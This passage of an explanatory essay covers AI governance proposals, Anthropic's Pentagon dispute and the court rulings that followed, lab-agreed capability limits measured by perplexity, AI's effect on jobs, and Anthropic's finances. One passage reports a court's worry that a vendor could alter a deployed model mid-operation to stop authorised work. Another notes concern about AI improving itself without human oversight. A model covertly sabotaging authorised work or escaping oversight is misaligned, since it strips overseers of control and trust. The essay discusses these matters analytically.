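Hassabis would rather have institutions make these decisions. In Paris he proposed an international research collaboration for the last few steps to AGI, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded by its member states. He also wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to monitor both sensible and riskier projects. He said something like the UN would ideally govern the whole arrangement, but the state of geopolitics made that seem impossible. Amodei agreed that the decisions were too big for any one person.

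A CERN for AGI would end the race by merging the competitors, so governments and companies would have to hand over their most valuable technology. CERN's members never had to do this, because particle physics has little immediate military or commercial use. An inspectorate would leave the competitors in place and check on them, which would require them to give up less and is more relevant to Amodei's worry about enforcement.

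In Davos, Minton Beddoes dismissed the CERN idea as "a million years from where we are". That was a fair description of January 2026 but a less persuasive reason to give up on inspections, since the IAEA was founded in 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals. They cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. For a similar bargain over AI, the United States and China would both have to fear the technology itself, or its spread to others, about as much as they fear each other. Hassabis made a more modest request in Davos for minimum safety standards that models must meet before deployment.

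### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Six weeks later Amodei was in a dispute with his own government over control. Anthropic had signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its models were the first from an AI lab to be used in work on classified networks. The contract barred the use of the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

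The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. It gave formal notice on 4 March, hours after the press published a memo from Amodei to his staff. In it he blamed the row on his failure to give Trump "dictator-style praise" and called OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon "safety theatre".

Amodei gave his first interview after the designation to Minton Beddoes. NDTV reported that he apologised for the memo and said it was not a "considered or refined" version of his thinking. When she asked if he would apologise to Trump, he said he had apologised to the people he was talking to. He still planned to sue, because he feared a "chilling" effect on Anthropic's business. The direct damage was smaller than Hegseth had threatened. He had first said that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic,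 but Amodei argued that the law applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, according to Fortune (2026).

The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei thought AI too powerful for either companies or governments to control fully, and that he wanted Congress to "step up" and legislate. He told Minton Beddoes that a technology this powerful never arrives this fast without some "precipitating event" that wakes people up. In Paris he had feared that the event would be a disaster, but he now hoped a contract dispute might be enough.

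Amodei also said that when some companies set a higher standard, others follow. The week's events supported this only partly, at best. OpenAI had signed within hours of the blacklisting, though Amodei conceded that it might since have improved its terms. Nonzero credited him with some courage but warned readers not to expect Anthropic's policy to prevent the horrors that an AI-equipped military could inflict. The red lines are narrow, since the surveillance rule protects only Americans and the weapons rule permits any system that keeps a human involved.

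The courts have since split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, which planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

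Henderson's distinction between open refusal and sabotage seems important for any lab that wants to limit what governments do with its models. A customer who is openly refused can still go to another supplier, which sabotage prevents. The majority's worry also has some basis, because a company that can update a model can change the model's behavior in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. As of 20 November the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it might be too late to recover its Pentagon work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified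 AI workload had already moved off Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A presidential memo in June had also barred vendors from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that the armed forces depend on. That settles much of the practical question of control in the government's favour, whichever side wins in court.

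### Agreed limits on capability

In the second half of 2026, the labs began to discuss the coordination that Amodei and Hassabis had said was missing. Hassabis called for a standards body in July. Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

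On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that each lab show its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They wanted limits even on AI that has the right goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman still has no red button, but his proposal for agreed stopping points is a long way from his position in 2024.

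Setting a limit requires a measure, and earlier in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity and published OpenAI's figures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores, so labs would agree not to go below a certain score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

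Pachocki suggested that each lab could adopt the common limits individually. That avoids the need for a treaty, but nothing would bind a lab that declines, in China or anywhere else. Mowshowitz thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures, and noted that publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage because competitors could see where it stood.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. He argued for pacing because alignment is still so uncertain that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but said that using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate. Loss does not depend on reinforcement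 learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stop at the agreed score and keep making its models better at AI research, the ability Kaplan most wants humans to oversee.

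## Jobs, growth and the labs' revenue

In January 2024, Altman and Nadella discussed AI's economic effects mostly in round numbers. Altman supposed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could do 10% of human tasks, though he said that was probably an overestimate. He said the real question was whether the next model could do 12%, 15% or 20%. Nadella put world output at $100trn a year and spending on information technology at 5% of that, and supposed that AI would double the share within five to ten years. He said nobody would make money unless the economy really grew.

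Nadella's calculation implies a minimum for that growth. If technology takes 10% of output, total output must reach about $105.6trn for the other 90% to remain worth $95trn. That requires growth of about 1.1% a year over ten years, or 2.1% over five.

Altman was counting tasks, and the effect on jobs depends on what employers do with the time they save. If AI takes over 20% of an office's work, the office can produce the same amount with 20% fewer people, or 25% more with the same people. According to The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show*, Altman and Nadella were convinced that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Nadella thought people would learn new skills and switch jobs faster, which would raise some wages and leave others "commoditised", meaning lower.

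### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's forecast was much more pessimistic. He first made it in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, where he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (by May 2030 at the latest) and push unemployment to 10–20%. The fields at risk included technology, finance, law and consulting.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs probably wouldn't raise American unemployment to 20%, the top of Amodei's range, without heavy losses among other workers too. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Even if nobody who lost one of these jobs found other work, the jobs would have to make up nearly 12% of the workforce for unemployment to reach 10%, and almost a third for it to reach 20%.

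He also changed the verb in his prediction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as predicting that AI will "disrupt" half of these jobs. AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it, so this version could more easily come true.

Axios contrasted Amodei's warning with Altman's claim from September 2024 that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That is true, but the comparison spans more than a century and leaves out how the lamplighters fared after they lost their jobs.

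### The argument in Davos

In January 2026 Minton Beddoes put the economists' case, saying that AI had so far had no discernible effect on the labour market. US unemployment had risen a little, but the studies she had seen attributed the rise to overhiring after the pandemic. If anything, she said, businesses were hiring to build up their AI. She also raised the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do must leave people jobless.

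Hassabis agreed with her about the near term. He expected AI to disrupt some jobs and create others that were more valuable and perhaps more meaningful. But he thought 2026 would bring the first effects on junior jobs and internships, and said he could already feel a slowdown in hiring. He advised undergraduates to become "unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, which are almost free and might prepare them for a profession better than a traditional internship. This advice would help one student more than a whole class, because if everyone masters the same tools, nobody stands out and the number of vacancies stays the same. Hassabis limited this outlook to roughly the next five years, and said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory".

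Amodei accepted that AI had had no effect on jobs when he made his forecast, but thought he now saw the beginnings of one in software. He could imagine Anthropic needing fewer junior and mid-level people. He also accepted that workers adapt, giving the example that 80% of people once farmed, and moved into factories and then offices as machines took over farm work. But he worried that AI would improve so fast that it would "overwhelm our ability to adapt".

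The fallacy shows that automation need not cause lasting unemployment, but does not rule it out. Farm workers could move to factories because a tractor cannot work on an assembly line. Amodei's essay calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and such a substitute could also do many of the new jobs.

*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more hopeful argument that Amodei tried out in May 2026, the Jevons paradox. It is named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive.

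Whether that saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose the price of the work also falls to a tenth, and sales grow by a factor of 10^*ε*, where *ε* measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Each unit takes a tenth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 10^(*ε* − 1). If *ε* is 1, employment stays the same. At 1.3 it doubles, and at 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds. The lump-of-labour assumption is the extreme case in which *ε* is zero and nine in ten workers lose their jobs. Even when a trade shrinks, its customers can spend their savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere, though this takes time. Amodei himself said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". By June he was again arguing that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

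### What would refute Amodei

Amodei has forecast that AI may be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, but that the loss of half of one category of jobs may take up to five. He admitted in Davos that the two forecasts "don't seem to line up", and explained the gap as the lag between what AI can do and what employers have used it to replace.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha summarises why he expects the lag to be short. Startups will help cautious companies adopt AI, and where that fails, they will replace them with firms that employ far fewer people. This is plausible for software but seems less so for law or banking, where a newcomer also needs licences and its clients' trust.

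Amodei's forecast can be tested because his dates limit the lag between the AI's arrival and its effect on jobs. If the AI he describes exists by early 2028 and entry-level white-collar employment is still near its 2025 level in May 2030, he will have been wrong about how fast employers replace people or how well workers adapt. If the AI arrives late, healthy employment in 2030 would refute his dates but would be little evidence of what AGI does to work. The forecast would be easier to test if he defined "entry-level" and said whether a job has to disappear to count as disrupted.

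Weak effects in 2026 do not yet refute his forecast. If job losses doubled every year and reached 50% in May 2030, they would still be just under 5% in December 2026.

### The evidence by December 2026

The most awkward findings for Amodei come from his own company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

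Comparing workers in the same economy at the same time helps rule out causes that affect everyone, such as a general slowdown. But it could miss the people Amodei is most worried about, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job does not count as an unemployed lawyer or programmer.

Hiring figures are more useful here and look worse. McCrory noted that over the past year hiring had softened for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, which fits Stanford research that described such workers as "canaries in the coal mine". This could mean that companies are leaving junior posts empty instead of dismissing people. But software is among the fields most exposed to AI, so the slowdown could also reflect software companies still correcting for their pandemic hiring boom. Exposed occupations that had no such boom would provide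 better evidence.

McCrory attributed the lack of wider damage to AI's uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* makes a similar argument. In it, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class. The article also cites James Manyika, a Google executive, on how much easier it is to automate a task than a job. But an occupation can survive and still employ fewer people. If AI does 60% of the work of five analysts, their employer can give the rest to two.

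National job figures looked healthy in the summer of 2026. McCrory noted that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Chiang notes in *Read With Me* that Amodei thought growth of 5–10% alongside 10% unemployment was possible, though it had never happened before. Unemployment was 4.2%, far below the 10% in that scenario.

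But the early stages of the job losses Amodei forecasts could be hard to see in such totals. If entry-level white-collar workers made up 12% of the workforce and AI had put 5% of them out of work, the unemployment rate would rise by at most 0.6 percentage points. A rise of that size over a year and a half would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

McCrory also pointed out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 for some occupations, including technical writers, data-entry workers and customer support staff. These are forecasts, so they cannot show that AI has already replaced anyone.

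There is strong evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but some evidence suggests it is causing trouble for people starting their careers. Hassabis and Amodei had both predicted trouble for junior workers, so this evidence does little to show which of them is right.

### Sharing the wealth, and life without work

Hassabis complained in Davos that far too few professional economists were thinking about what happens after AGI. The studies above do not cover this, because they measure how current AI affects existing jobs. He thought there might be ways to share the new wealth fairly but was not sure the world had the institutions to do it. The following month he told a Fortune podcast that he expected a "new renaissance" in 10 to 15 years, with "radical abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*).

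Hassabis lost sleep over the prospect of people losing the meaning and purpose they get from their jobs. He was optimistic even about this, because people already do many things for no economic gain, from extreme sports to art, and he expected humanity to explore the stars. But much of the purpose in a job comes from other people depending on the work, and a hobby does not usually replace that.

Amodei had said in the 2025 Axios interview that democracy relies on the average person having leverage through creating economic value. A government payment can replace a worker's income, but people who live on it can't go on strike. Fairer distribution would therefore not fully address his concern.

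His remedies are mostly taxes. He suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which Axios thought might raise trillions of dollars. At that rate, raising even $1trn a year would require revenue of about $33trn, a third of world output by Nadella's figure. In his 2026 essay he proposed progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies' profits, and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version they would get a bad one "designed by a mob", Fortune (2026) reported. By June he was also calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

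Minton Beddoes told Hassabis that globalisation had displaced some workers in the 1990s, that governments had done too little for them, and that the public backlash had led to "where we are now". She asked whether AI would provoke governments into doing "stupid things". Hassabis thought the risk was real and people's fears reasonable. He wanted the industry to produce more unequivocal benefits, such as AlphaFold, cures for diseases and new sources of energy.

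Globalisation brought widespread benefits, including cheaper goods, but they did not stop the backlash from people who had lost their livelihoods. If AI follows the same pattern, its benefits will not prevent a backlash either. On stage with Amodei in May 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, offered America's aid for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement as a model for helping people cope with AI. He then conceded that it had not worked, because the benefits were too hard to get. Aid for people who lose out to AI could be harder to design, because nobody can identify the graduates a law firm would have hired, whereas a closed factory has a list of former employees.

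### Whether an independent lab can pay its way

The labs need the technology that might replace junior workers to earn enough to cover its costs. In Davos, Minton Beddoes asked whether independent labs could last until the revenue came in. Amodei argued that revenue grows as models become more capable, and said Anthropic's had gone from zero to $100m in 2023, to $1bn in 2024 and to $10bn in 2025. He did not know whether the curve would continue, and said "it would be crazy if it did".

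These figures make sense only as annual rates reached at the end of each year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives an annualised rate of just over $9bn by January 2026. Anthropic's actual sales in 2025 were about $4.6bn, judging by the accounts in its October 2026 share-sale filing and the November update quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The first three revenue figures in the table are estimates, calculated from the half-year total and the quarterly growth rates.

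| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | About $2.0bn | – | $8bn |
| First, 2026 | About $4.7bn | 132% | $19bn |
| Second, 2026 | About $11.6bn | 144% | $46bn |
| Third, 2026 | About $17bn | 47% | $68bn |

Another year of tenfold growth would take Anthropic's annual revenue rate to roughly $100bn by the end of 2026. Amodei called that outcome crazy, but Anthropic would reach it if revenue grew by 47% in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third. Growth has slowed sharply, though, and a fourth-quarter increase of 25% would leave the annual rate nearer $85bn.

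Profit is harder to judge. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), but $72.4bn of it was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and its liability on them grew as its valuation rose. The operating loss was $693m, down from $2.1bn a year earlier. Excluding staff share awards and some charitable gifts, Anthropic reported a profit of $1.6bn. Its operations generated cash for the first time, $3.9bn in six months. In 2025 it had told investors that it expected to break even by the end of 2028.

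This answers Minton Beddoes's question well, since the revenue arrived before the money ran out. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3bn from investors when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, and its market value briefly passed $2trn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The Register, which Tsai quotes, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $1trn, or almost 15 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing fast. It also depends on its rivals, because nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which employs Hassabis.
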